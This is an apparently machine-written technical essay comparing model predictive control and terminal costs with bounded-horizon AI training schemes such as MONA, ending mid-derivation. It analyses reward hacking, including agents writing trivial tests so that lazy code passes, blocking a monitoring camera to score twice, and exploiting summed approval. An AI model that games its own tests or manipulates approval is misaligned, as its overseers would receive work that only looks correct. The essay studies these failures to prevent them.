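# Receding-horizon control and terminal costs as a model for training with a bounded horizon

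## Planning over a window and training over a window

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC), is a way to control a system whose future is too long to plan in full. The controller looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the best sequence of actions for those steps, taking into account an estimated cost for everything after them. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the system's new state. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used the method since the 1980s, and it later spread to power grids and vehicles.

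Some proposals for training AI agents have a similar structure. Trainers reinforce each action based on what happens over a few steps, and use the judgment of a person or another model in place of later outcomes. Control engineers keep the window short because planning over a long one takes too much computation, whereas trainers keep it short because a long one gives the agent room to find strategies that score well but that nobody wanted. Control engineers have proved a good deal about short windows, which raises the question of how much of it also applies to training.

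### The receding-horizon loop

A house is at 18 °C at five in the morning. Each hour of heating warms it by 1 °C, and each hour without heating cools it by 1 °C. An hour of heating costs 1 unit before seven and 3 units after, and the family wants the house at 20 °C when they get up at seven. The controller works in one-hour steps, with a window length N of two.

The controller measures the state (the temperature and the time), then uses a model (those warming and cooling rates) to predict where each plan would lead. Heating for both hours costs 2 and brings the house to 20 °C. Heating for one hour costs 1 and leaves it at 18 °C, and not heating costs nothing and leaves it at 16 °C. The stage cost, which is the cost of each step inside the window, is just the electricity. If only stage costs count, the best plan is to leave the heating off.

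The terminal cost corrects this by adding an estimate of the cost still to come, based on the state at the end of the window. The family will have to make up every missing degree at the day rate. An hour of heating then costs 3 and leaves the house two degrees warmer than an hour without heating, so each missing degree costs about 1.5. With the terminal cost included, the three plans cost 2, 4 and 6, and heating for both hours is the cheapest.

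The controller now turns the heating on for one hour and leaves the second hour undecided. At six it measures the temperature again. Perhaps somebody left the back door open, and the house is at 18.4 °C instead of the planned 19 °C. The controller makes a new plan starting from 18.4 °C, over a window that now runs until eight.

Keviczky (2006), in *Receding Horizon Control*, a set of lecture slides from Caltech, defines the method as this cycle: solve a finite problem from the current state, apply the first part of the answer, and repeat. Discarding the rest of each plan lets the controller respond to the open door, but it also means that the path the house actually takes need not match any of the plans. Keviczky stresses that the actual path and the plans can differ even with a perfect model and no disturbances, because each new plan takes in a step that the last one ignored. A run can therefore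 be bad even if every step in it is the first step of an optimal plan.

### Why engineers accept a finite window

Ideally, a controller would minimize cost over the whole future. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that this is usually intractable because the horizon is infinite, the solution must be a rule covering every possible state, and the costs are averages over random events. MPC simplifies the problem by solving it only for the current state, cutting the horizon to N steps and, in its most common form, replacing the random world with a deterministic model. The solution is then a short list of numbers that a computer can find between one measurement and the next.

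Receding-horizon control is also attractive because the optimizer can handle constraints directly, such as a boiler's maximum output or a temperature that a reactor must never exceed. This matters in process industries because the efficient operating point often lies at the limit of what the plant allows. Keviczky notes that controllers in these industries may update only every few hours, which left enough time for the computation when computers were slow.

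How much performance is lost by shortening the horizon depends on what the engineer puts in place of the missing part. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) reports results from a simulated problem that runs for 24 days. Standard MPC cost 54.6% more than the plan that was optimal over all 24 days, while a simple rule-based policy cost 39.6% more. When the designers used that same policy to guide where the window should end and what the end state should cost, MPC's excess cost fell to 5.4%. In this simulation, optimizing over a window did worse than following a fixed rule until the end of the window carried some information about what came after it. This is only one problem, and the gap will vary a great deal from case to case.

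### Rewards, value-to-go and the sign convention

Reinforcement learning starts from the same ideal problem but usually solves it by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, which control engineers would call the plant. The agent's policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each action the agent receives a reward, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. A discount reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, while a window leaves out all rewards after the next N steps.

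Value-to-go is the expected total reward still to come from a state, given how the agent will act from there. (The qualification matters, since the same state is worth more to an agent that will play well from it.) When the agent will act optimally, value-to-go obeys the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state and E the average over chance:

V∗(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V∗(s′)] }

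So the best achievable total comes from the action that best balances the reward now against the value of the state it leads to. Anyone who knew V∗ could act optimally by looking one step ahead. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, treats MPC as a way to use this equation without knowing V∗, by substituting an approximation and looking several steps ahead. He finds the same architecture in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through moves and countermoves, then scores the positions at the end of the search with a neural network trained beforehand, which serves as the terminal cost.

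Control minimizes costs, while training maximizes rewards, so we can translate between them by setting the reward equal to minus the cost. Value-to-go is then minus cost-to-go, which reverses inequalities, so an upper bound on cost becomes a lower bound on value. For example, if heating the house can never cost more than 5 units from here, its value-to-go is at least −5. An estimate that understates the cost also overstates the value. However, control theory tends to assume, as Bertsekas does, that stage costs are never negative and that the target state costs nothing. Training rewards are often positive, which makes the corresponding costs negative, so changing the signs is not enough to carry over a theorem that relies on this assumption.

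### Reward hacking and MONA

An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. This can happen because the measured reward, which the training signal records, differs from the intended reward, which is what the designers want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough to earn the high score, as when a chatbot flatters the user. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps working together.

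Their main example is a programming task with two steps. A step here ends when a reward arrives or the environment responds, so it can be a whole message rather than a single word. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, receives a request in ordinary language and first writes ten test cases for it. Another language model scores the tests between 0 and 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the problem. The agent then writes the code, and the code's score depends on how many of the agent's own tests it passes.

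An agent asked for a function that decides whether a number is prime can exploit this loophole by writing ten tests that all use prime numbers. Every test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes all ten. That program would fail a more varied set of tests, and the agent gains nothing from writing weak tests unless a later reward depends on them.

Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This requires an overseer (the person, model or procedure that judges the agent's work) who can recognize the bad behavior, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail once agents find strategies that people cannot follow. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), instead limits which rewards can reinforce an action, without relying on detection. Ordinary reinforcement learning is outcome-based training, in which the reward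 of the whole episode reinforces every action in it, while MONA reinforces each action only with the reward for its own step. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, that reward includes approval, the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn long plans from the overseer's foresight.

In the programming task, the two methods used the same scores, but only outcome-based training also credited the code's score to the test-writing step. During training, both kinds of agent tried writing simple tests and code that exploited them, but only outcome-based training reinforced this behavior. Over ten random seeds, the agents trained on outcomes learned to do it and earned high measured reward, but their code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests never used in training. The MONA agents earned lower measured reward and wrote better code.

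This is good evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence about what happens in practice. The researchers built the environment so that the trick would be available. They also told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. They say this probably affected how it explored and learned. MONA also doesn't rule out a single-step hack, in which the agent looks at its tests at the second step and hard-codes the expected answers one by one.

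MONA relies on both short-sighted optimization and an approval signal. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a follow-up to one of the original gridworld experiments, Heath (2026) points out that a short-sighted agent can still stumble on hacks that are rewarded immediately, and that an agent that plans over many steps can manipulate the approval signal.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, preferring to increase monitoring. They reasoned that those systems could do only limited harm, while the loss of performance might be real. Their example of such a loss is Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. An overseer who took it for a blunder would not approve it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

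### One objective for both

A single formula covers both the heating controller and the agent that writes tests. Start in state s₀ and choose the policy that maximizes

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹ r(s_N₋₁, a_N₋₁) + γᴺ V̂(s_N) ]

The first N terms are stage rewards. The last term is the terminal value, an estimate V̂ of the value-to-go from the state at the end of the window. Reiter and colleagues write the same expression using costs instead of rewards, as the first step from the ideal problem towards MPC.

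If N is the length of the whole episode, the terminal value is zero and the formula becomes outcome-based training. With N = 1, the formula is one reward plus an estimate of the value of everything after it. This is MONA, with approval serving as γV̂. Values in between give other forms of bounded-horizon training, which Farquhar and colleagues also discuss, using their own multi-step formula.

To illustrate the effect of N, suppose that varied and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, that honest code passes six of the ten varied tests, earning 0.6, and that lazy code passes all ten trivial tests, earning 1. With N = 2 and no discount, the honest strategy earns 1.5 and the lazy strategy earns 1.9, so training pushes the agent towards trivial tests. With N = 1, the test-writing step earns 0.9 either way, so training doesn't favour trivial tests, and it would favour varied tests if the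 overseer preferred them.

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) restates the standard result that if the terminal cost is the exact optimal cost-to-go, any window of one step or more yields the optimal policy. This assumes the same discounting throughout and no constraints beyond the window. An exact terminal cost is ideal for a control engineer, but its equivalent would bring back the hack in the test-writing example. A terminal value that is exact for the measured reward is 1 after trivial tests and 0.6 after varied ones, so the one-step totals are again 1.9 and 1.5, and the agent again favors trivial tests. Shortening the window therefore protects against the hack only because the overseer's estimate differs from the exact value of the measured reward.

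An MPC controller chooses all N actions in a window together, as one plan. In training with N greater than 1, however, the second action in a window is also the first action of the next one, and the agent learns to choose it based on the rewards in that later window. Rewards beyond the window can therefore still influence training indirectly, which does not happen when N = 1. Farquhar and colleagues call the dynamics with N greater than 1 hard to predict, though probably more benign than those of optimizing over the whole episode.

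### What corresponds to what

Researchers, including Bertsekas and Reiter and colleagues, have studied closely how MPC relates to reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues argue for MONA using reinforcement learning and causal diagrams, without control theory. A brief search found no published comparison between MPC and MONA, or approval-based training more generally. The closest work was *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, which uses predictive planning from control to steer a language model while it is answering, without changing its training. The correspondences below are therefore an analysis, not an established result.

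| In control | In bounded-horizon training | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Environment | Good. The difference is mostly one of vocabulary. |
| Window length N | Number of steps whose rewards reinforce an action | Good for N = 1, looser for longer windows. |
| Stage cost | Stage reward with the sign reversed | Doubtful. Control takes the stage cost to be the right one, while the measured reward may not be the intended one. |
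| Terminal cost | Approval | Good in its role, doubtful in its form. A terminal cost attaches to the state reached, approval to the action taken. |
| Model | The overseer's understanding of what actions lead to | Doubtful. The agent itself may learn without any explicit model. |
| Terminal set | States from which the overseer knows a safe way to continue | Doubtful. MONA does not require a step to end in such a state. |
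| Stability | Behavior that stays as intended over a long run | Very doubtful. Most training tasks have no target state to return to. |

The model row doesn't show that the two methods differ in who makes the predictions. An MPC controller runs its model forward at every step and can compare the prediction with what happens next. Under MONA, the overseer makes the predictions, and Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval should not depend on the observed consequences of the action, because that would reintroduce the hacks. The overseer's model of the world therefore doesn't get the correction that the heating controller's model gets every hour.

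In control, a terminal set is a region that the system must be in when the window ends, chosen so that there is a simple and safe way to continue from anywhere inside it. An equivalent for agents might be a set of states from which a person could take over the work, but someone would have to add it to the method.

A running system is stable if it stays near its target and returns to it after a disturbance. In their comparison of the two fields, Reiter and colleagues describe stability theory as strong in MPC and minor in reinforcement learning. Bertsekas uses a broader definition, under which a policy is stable if its total cost is finite from every state, but he warns that this may mean little in games or wherever the discount factor is below 1. If rewards are bounded and discounted, every policy has a finite total, so even the agent that writes ten trivial tests counts as stable.

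## What the terminal value has to measure

A terminal value is assigned to a state, while an overseer who gives approval usually judges an action. In a one-step window the difference hardly matters, because all the actions being compared start from the same state. In a longer window the agent may collect approval several times, and the sum represents the future correctly only if the overseer reports the right quantity.

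### Values, improvements and marks

Suppose an agent has to push a box into a hole and has just pushed it one square closer. An overseer might report how good the new position is, say 0.8 where finishing earns 1, which is an estimate of value-to-go, V̂(s′). The overseer might instead report how much the push improved the agent's prospects. If the old position was worth 0.7, the improvement is 0.1. When training discounts later rewards, the improvement is γV̂(s′) − V̂(s). Or the overseer might give the push nine out of ten because it was a sensible move, without forecasting any reward.

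Farquhar and colleagues use all three forms of approval. They define approval as the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. But in their proofs that MONA can match an optimal policy or improve on an expert's, approval is the value of the next state. In Camera Dropbox, a gridworld where the agent pushes boxes into a hole, they used the computed value function of a policy that does the task as intended. Their tasks for language models use marks, such as the score for the agent's tests.

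With N = 1, values and improvements lead to the same choice. The agent compares r + γV̂(s′) across actions, and subtracting V̂(s) changes each total by the same amount. A mark also works if reward plus mark ranks the available actions correctly.

Marks cause more trouble in longer windows because they have no common unit. In the programming task, the test-writing score has a tenth of the weight of the code's score. This weight doesn't affect which tests score best under MONA, but under outcome-based training it determines how the two scores trade off. A perfect score for writing all ten tests is then worth no more than passing one extra test. Total marks also grow with the number of steps. If every sensible step earns 0.8, a route of ten sensible steps earns 8 and a route of three earns 2.4, even if both end in the same place. The agent could not add steps in either language-model task, because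 both have exactly two.

What people have in mind when they give a mark is partly an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues cite research that found human feedback often contains foresight, which an advantage function can model. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behavior from that state, or r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s). This already includes the stage reward r, so a trainer who adds r again counts it twice and halves the weight of the future relative to r.

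### Improvements add up to a terminal value

Suppose the agent receives improvements over a window of three steps, without discounting. The total is

[V̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + [V̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)] + [V̂(s₃) − V̂(s₂)] = V̂(s₃) − V̂(s₀)

Every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. The same happens with a discount and any N, because the k-th improvement has weight γᵏ:

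Σ γᵏ [γV̂(s_k₊₁) − V̂(s_k)] = γᴺ V̂(s_N) − V̂(s₀), summing from k = 0 to N − 1

The first term on the right is the terminal value from the window objective. The second is the value of the agent's current state, which no plan can change. Rewarding improvements at every step therefore gives the same ranking of plans as rewarding the terminal value once. This also holds on average when events are random.

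The overseer has to deduct for setbacks as carefully as they reward progress. If they give a reward of 0.1 when the agent moves toward the hole but fail to deduct it when the agent moves away, the agent can gain 0.1 on every round trip.

The overseer's reports also have to include the discount. With γ = 0.9, the correct report for an agent that stands still in a state worth 0.99 is 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.99, or about −0.1, because the agent has delayed the same prospects by one step. An overseer who compares the two states without the discount sees no change and reports 0. If the agent could collect that 0.99 at any time, this overseer's approval would make it indifferent between collecting now and collecting later.

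### Shaping an episode and shaping a window

Reinforcement learning researchers know these improvements as potential-based reward shaping. Shaping adds a bonus to the reward to help an agent learn, but a careless bonus can change what the agent learns. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) avoids this for any function Φ of the state (the "potential"). *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) restates that this bonus preserves the ordering of policies, so the optimal policy stays the same.

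The shaping rewards telescope to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Over a whole run, the first term vanishes, either because the discount shrinks it to zero or because the episode ends in a state with zero potential. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. In a short window, the first term remains and can determine which policy is chosen.

Farquhar and colleagues call approval "a kind of reward shaping", which describes its form correctly but could mislead readers about what protects against hacks. In the test-writing example, varied tests led to a total of 1.5 and trivial tests to 1.9. Suppose the overseer values the state after varied tests at 0.6 and the state after trivial tests at 0.1, and rewards the change in value at both steps. After the first step, the agent with varied tests is 0.5 ahead. But the episode ends at the second step, where the value drops to zero and the change is −0.6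 for varied tests and −0.1 for trivial ones. These deductions cancel the earlier gains, so trivial tests still lead by 0.4 in total. With N = 1, the second step's deduction doesn't count toward the test-writing step, so varied tests stay ahead. The overseer's approval is the same in both cases, and it changes which tests the agent favors only when the window excludes the later deduction.

Cheng and colleagues worked on the same combination for a different purpose, which was to make learning faster. An agent with a shaped reward still has to work out consequences over the full horizon, even if the potential already contains that information. They therefore shorten the horizon as well. Their method takes a guess h at the optimal value function and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

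r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)], with discount λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original problem, and at λ = 0 it has the one-step form of MONA. Values in between amount to a window of random length, which closes after each step with probability 1 − λ and so lasts 1/(1 − λ) steps on average. When the window closes, the agent receives the value of the state it has reached. The agent gets a share of the value at every step, but the shares add up to one. The method is also close to shaping, because Cheng and colleagues show that the reshaped reward differs from the shaped one, under the shorter discount, only by another potential-based bonus.

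Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with 30 random seeds. On a task in which an arm had to reach a goal and got no credit for coming close, a standard algorithm did poorly with both the original and the shaped reward, while the method with the shorter horizon reached the best performance much faster. Shaping alone did worse than the original reward, which they put down partly to the algorithm's sensitivity to the scale of rewards. This is good evidence that a value estimate helps more when the horizon is also short. It doesn't bear on reward hacking, because the rewards in these tasks were the intended ones. Cheng and colleagues also raise λ toward 1 during training, so that the agent finally optimizes the true long-term return. If the measured reward has a loophole, that schedule restores the agent's incentive to exploit it.

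### An agent that keeps waiting

An overseer might well report the full value of the new state after every step, and a trainer might add all these reports to the reward. If the window has more than one step, the reward then counts the same future several times.

Suppose scoring gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, each step (including the one that scores) subtracts 0.01, and there is no discount. The agent is in a state where it can score at any time. The overseer values this state at 0.99, which is correct, and values the finished task at 0. The window has three steps.

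If the agent receives the terminal value once, scoring immediately earns 0.99, waiting for two steps and then scoring earns 0.97, and waiting for all three earns −0.03 + 0.99 = 0.96, so the agent scores at once. If it receives the full value after every step, scoring immediately still earns 0.99, because the task is over. But each step of waiting now earns −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98, so waiting twice and then scoring earns 2.95.

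| What the agent receives besides the stage reward | Score at once | Wait twice, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal value, once | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Improvement after every step | 0 | −0.02 |
| A share of the value after every step (λ = 2/3) | 0.99 | 0.973 |
| Full value after every step | 0.99 | 2.95 |

The best plan with the full value at every step ends in scoring, but the agent never scores. It takes the plan's first step, which is to wait, and is then in the same state with a new three-step window. The same plan is still the best, so it waits again. After fifty steps it has lost 0.50 and scored nothing. Each of its plans would have ended in scoring, so this is an extreme case of the gap between planned and actual paths in receding-horizon control.

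Better forecasts would not help in this example, because the overseer's estimate is already perfect. The value of 0.99 already includes the reward for scoring, and the agent collects it again each time it delays scoring by a step. With N = 1 there is only one report to add, so the problem disappears, and scoring earns 0.99 while waiting earns 0.98. The problem appears as soon as N = 2, because waiting once and then scoring earns 1.97.

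The terminal form can also lead to waiting if the overseer's scale has the wrong zero. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the value of every state does not change how well their method performs, but the constant has to apply to finished tasks too. If the overseer rates all unfinished states one point higher and still gives finished tasks 0, the state before scoring is worth 1.99. Waiting for three steps then earns 1.96, which is more than scoring earns. This could easily happen if the rating scale starts at 1 or the software stops collecting ratings once the task is over.

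Cheng and colleagues say that only the relative ordering of states matters, which is a little too strong. Halving every value keeps the order but also halves how much reward the agent will give up to reach a better state. Their own example partly supports the claim. In a chain of ten states where the best policy always moves right, they compared two guesses at the value function, one from a policy that moves at random and one from a short-sighted policy that does better than random from the starting state. The guess from the random policy led the agent to optimal behavior with a much shorter horizon, because its values followed the same trend along the chain as the optimal ones. The other guess gave the wrong policy at λ = 0.5. A policy that performs better therefore doesn't always provide the better terminal value.

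### MONA's multi-step formula

Farquhar and colleagues propose M-step myopia as a middle way between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. They separate the instantaneous reward rᴵ from the approval rᴬ, and their formula, starting from step 0, maximizes

E[ rᴵ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴹ rᴵ(s_M, a_M) ] + rᴬ(s_M₊₁, a_M₊₁)

The paper describes M as the number of steps considered in planning, but the sum contains M + 1 rewards. According to the appendix, M = 1 should give MONA, but the sum then contains two rewards. M = 0 leaves one reward but adds approval of the next action instead of the action the agent is choosing, so no value of M gives the one-step objective.

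The approval also has no discount. With γ = 0.9 and M = 9, the formula adds ten rewards and then counts approval at full weight, whereas a terminal value ten steps ahead would have a weight of about 0.35. The approval is also for an action outside the window. If approval means the value of the state an action leads to, as it does in the proofs, the formula omits the reward for step M + 1, because the sum stops after step M and approval covers only what comes after step M + 1. If approval means improvement, it depends little on the state reached by the end of the window. An agent that made a mess inside the window and then began to clean it up could get more credit than one that never made a mess.

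These are probably notation errors. A consistent version would sum M rewards and add γᴹ⁻¹ rᴬ(s_M₋₁, a_M₋₁), the discounted approval of the last action in the window. With M = 1, this is MONA. If approval is γV̂ of the next state, it is the terminal-value objective with N = M.

The appendix describes a different calculation for the gridworld experiments. Value iteration works backward, starting with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly replacing each state's value with the highest available sum of reward and next-state value. After M rounds, the values account for rewards up to M steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues write that to turn this into MONA, they "only need to add the foresight approval to the reward" and run M rounds.

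Taken literally, this adds approval in every round. That is correct when M = 1, but when M is greater than 1 the result depends on what approval contains. If approval is the improvement in value at each step, the sum telescopes. If it is the full value of the next state, the calculation has the form that produces waiting, and the rewards in Camera Dropbox are close to those in the example above, with 1 for each box in the hole and a penalty of 0.01 per step. The appendix says that the researchers used the value function of the intended policy as approval, but not whether they took differences in value between steps. It also says that running one round for each step of the episode is standard value iteration. That fits approval given as a terminal value or as improvements, since both drop out of the comparison over a full episode, but it doesn't fit adding the full value at every step.

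The published results show no sign of waiting either. With perfect approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended. Agents with longer windows more often learned to block the camera that watches the hole, which let them score twice. Farquhar and colleagues report that longer windows also tended to improve performance. Agents that kept waiting would have failed the task more often. The released code includes the gridworld and shows which form the experiments used. The wording of the appendix is not enough to conclude that anything went wrong. The missing discount in the main formula would not have mattered, because the value iteration in the appendix doesn't discount. According to Heath, the public version with a neural network also uses γ = 1.

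Heath's multi-step objective is the discounted sum of approval over all h steps of the window, with no separate reward. In his experiments with learned approval, approval is the predicted probability that the agent will behave as intended minus the predicted probability that it will hack. This score measures how promising the situation is, not how much it has changed. With h = 4, an agent can collect approval repeatedly while the prospects remain good, so it could in principle have an incentive to wait.

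Most of Heath's agents failed the task, which he attributes to too little training. They trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. His best run with learned approval did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and it used h = 1, where summing approval cannot cause waiting. To distinguish the effect of too little training from that of summing approval, one could train agents with h = 4 for much longer, once with approval as a level and once with approval as a difference, and count how often they stand next to the hole without scoring.

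### Cutting off the future and fading it

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to shorten the horizon by fixing the number of steps rather than by lowering the discount factor. This counts rewards within those steps in full and gives later ones no direct influence.

With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its weight, so a payoff of 200 at that distance still outweighs a loss of 1 today. If rewards can never exceed 1 per step, everything from step fifty onward adds up to at most about 0.05, and a distant hack can change the choice only between actions whose values are otherwise nearly equal.

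In the test-writing example, the two kinds of tests differ only in what the code earns afterwards, which is 0.6 with varied tests and 1 with trivial ones. With a discount factor of 0.01 and no further approval, the totals are 0.906 and 0.91. Trivial tests have the higher total at any discount factor above zero, though a very small one would make the difference hard to learn from noisy data. A window of one step removes the difference.

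Discounting that weakens a distant hack also weakens rewards that the designers want the agent to pursue. Reducing a reward ten steps away to below 1% of its weight takes a discount factor γ of about 0.63, which also reduces a reward three steps away to a quarter of its weight. In the chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues halved the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 and added nothing to make up for the reduced weight on later rewards. The agent became very short-sighted and no longer followed the optimal policy.

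The formula with λ restores some of that future through the value estimate, but it still counts later rewards. Suppose again that the overseer values the state after varied tests at 0.6 and the state after trivial tests at 0.1. With no other discount, the test-writing step then earns 0.9 + 0.6 for varied tests at any λ, and 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9λ for trivial ones. The agent chooses varied tests as long as λ is below 5/9, which corresponds to an average window of 2.25 steps. If the overseer's preference for varied tests were weaker, λ would have to be smaller, but with a hard cut-off after one step, any preference for them is enough.

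## How long a window must be when nothing stands for the future

Without approval, or any other terminal value, an agent ignores everything after its window. This can still work if the window is long enough. Control theorists have worked out the required length, which depends mainly on how large a penalty the agent accumulates while recovering from a bad state.

### A controller that lets the system run away

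Control theorists call a target asymptotically stable if, for any distance ε, there is a distance δ such that every run starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it and approaches it over time. If each step multiplies x, the system's signed distance from the target, by a fixed factor, the target is stable in this sense exactly when that factor lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a system left alone doubles its distance x from the target at every step, and the controller can push it by u, so the next state is 2x + u. The stage cost is x² + 10u², which penalizes pushing more heavily than being off target. There is no terminal cost.

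Write p_N x² for the lowest possible cost of an N-step window starting from x. An empty window costs nothing, so p₀ = 0. At the start of a window, the controller chooses the u that minimizes

x² + 10u² + p_N₋₁ (2x + u)²

The last term is the lowest cost of the remaining N − 1 steps. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2p_N₋₁ x / (10 + p_N₋₁), which moves the system to 20x / (10 + p_N₋₁). Putting this u back into the cost gives

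p_N = 1 + 40 p_N₋₁ / (10 + p_N₋₁)

This is the Riccati recursion for this system. Starting from zero, it gives 1, 4.64, 13.67 and 24.10.

| Window length N | Each step multiplies x by | x after ten steps, starting from 1 | Total cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1,024 | unlimited |
| 2 | 1.82 | 395 | unlimited |
| 3 | 1.37 | 23 | unlimited |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.005 | 32.0 |

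With N = 1, a push is penalized and brings no benefit inside the window, so the controller never pushes. With N = 2, the controller counts the benefit of a push for only one later state. The system settles only when p_N₋₁ is above 10, which first happens at N = 4. All five controllers have a perfect model and apply the first step of an optimal plan, but the system still diverges under three of them.

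The controller with N = 4 never plans to settle the system either. Starting from 1, its plan takes x to 0.84, 1.15, 2.10 and 4.20, because pushing near the end of the window barely lowers the planned cost. But it carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again, so x actually goes to 0.84, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.51. The lowest possible total cost is 31.3. The total is 60% higher than that with N = 4 and only 2% higher with N = 5. With a suitable terminal cost, even a one-step window would settle this system.

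### The window has to outlast the payback time

A small example shows the same problem. Suppose staying costs 1 per step, while moving costs 2 once and makes every later step free. Over a window of N steps, staying costs N and moving immediately costs 2. With N = 1 the agent stays, with N = 2 it is indifferent, and with N = 3 it moves.

After 100 steps, the agent with N = 1 has accumulated a cost of 100 instead of 2. The growing total never changes its decision, because each new window presents the same choice. A coding agent faces this choice if a chore takes half an hour every day and automating it would take one hour. If it plans one day at a time, it will keep doing the chore by hand.

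If moving costs m and staying costs 1 per step, the agent moves only if its window N is longer than m steps. With m = 10, an agent with N = 9 never moves, but one with N = 11 moves at once. Increasing N can therefore have no effect until N exceeds m, when the agent's behavior changes abruptly.

### A longer window can do worse

A homeowner with a leaking roof can have it rebuilt, which costs 4 a day for two days and nothing afterwards, or patched, which costs 5 today and nothing tomorrow. On the third day the patch fails and causes damage costing 20. The homeowner cannot switch options once the work has begun.

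With a one-day window, the homeowner compares 4 for rebuilding with 5 for patching, and rebuilds for a total of 8. With a two-day window, rebuilding costs 8 and patching costs 5, so the homeowner patches the roof and pays 25 in total. With a three-day window, rebuilding costs 8 and patching costs 25, so the homeowner rebuilds again. The one-day window does better than the two-day window by luck, because patching costs more on the first day.

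Farquhar and colleagues say that a longer optimization horizon generally, though not always, makes a system more powerful and gives it more potential for multi-step reward hacking. The roof example is an exception to the rule about power. It involves no reward hacking, because the stage costs are the homeowner's real costs.

Control theorists know this effect too. Cai, Li and colleagues, in *On Infinite Time Performance of Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers*, credit Di Palma and Magni with a 2007 counterexample showing that a longer window need not improve performance. Grüne and Rantzer (2007), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, mention what is probably the same result and say it concerns linear systems with a terminal cost. If so, adding a terminal cost does not by itself guarantee that longer windows do better.

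If stage costs are never negative and there is no terminal cost, lengthening the window never lowers the cost of the best plan, and any increase brings it closer to the true optimum. For the roof, the best plans cost 4, 5 and 8 as the window grows. The two-day window gives a better estimate of the roof's cost than the one-day window but leads to a worse decision.

### A guarantee from the falling window cost

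Grüne and Rantzer give a condition under which a bare window is long enough. Let V_N(x) be the lowest cost of an N-step window from state x, let ℓ be the stage cost the controller pays there, and let x⁺ be the state it reaches. Suppose that some number α between 0 and 1 satisfies, in every state,

V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − αℓ

Every unit of cost incurred then lowers the window cost by at least α. When we add up these inequalities over a run, the intermediate window costs cancel, as the overseer's reports of improvement did. So α times the total cost is at most V_N of the starting state. Since the window counts only part of the future, V_N is no higher than the optimal cost of the whole run. The total cost is therefore at most the optimum divided by α. With α = 0.5, for example, it is at most twice the optimum.

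In the runaway system with N = 4, starting from x = 1, the controller incurs a cost of 14.3 in the first step, and the window cost falls from 24.1 to 17.2. That gives α = 0.48 and guarantees a total cost of at most 65, compared with an actual total of 50.1. With N = 3, the window cost rises from 13.7 to 25.5 after one step, so there is no guarantee.

Moving the window forward drops its first step and adds a new one at the end. Dropping the first step lowers the window cost by ℓ, and adding the new one raises it by V_N(x⁺) − V_N₋₁(x⁺), so the window cost rises when the new step adds more than ℓ. The share of ℓ left after subtracting this increase is α. A longer window gives the controller more time to bring the state closer to its target before the new step, so that step usually adds less.

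A short window can also make an agent look as if it had different goals. Grüne and Rantzer recall that, under suitable conditions, a receding-horizon controller is optimal over the infinite future for an adjusted stage cost, which subtracts the extra cost of the newly visible step. In the runaway system this adjusted cost is 6.9x² for N = 4, about half the actual stage cost. For N = 3 it is −11.9x², which rewards distance from the target. Grüne and Rantzer consider the result useful only when the adjusted cost isn't negative. But someone who inferred the controller's goal from its behavior could easily conclude that the goal is to be far from the target, even though the controller's stage cost is correct.

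### Computing the window from the cost of recovery

To choose N in advance, an engineer needs an upper bound on the cost of the newly visible step. Grüne and Rantzer get one by assuming that the lowest window cost from any state is at most C times the stage cost the controller incurs there. They also assume that the best two-step cost is at most C times the best one-step cost. The controllability constant C measures the cost of recovering from a bad state relative to the cost of one step. They write C as γ + 1, but here γ already stands for the discount factor.

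Their analysis then gives α = 1 − (C − 1)ᴺ / Cᴺ⁻², which is positive if

N > 2 + 2 ln(C − 1) / [ln C − ln(C − 1)]

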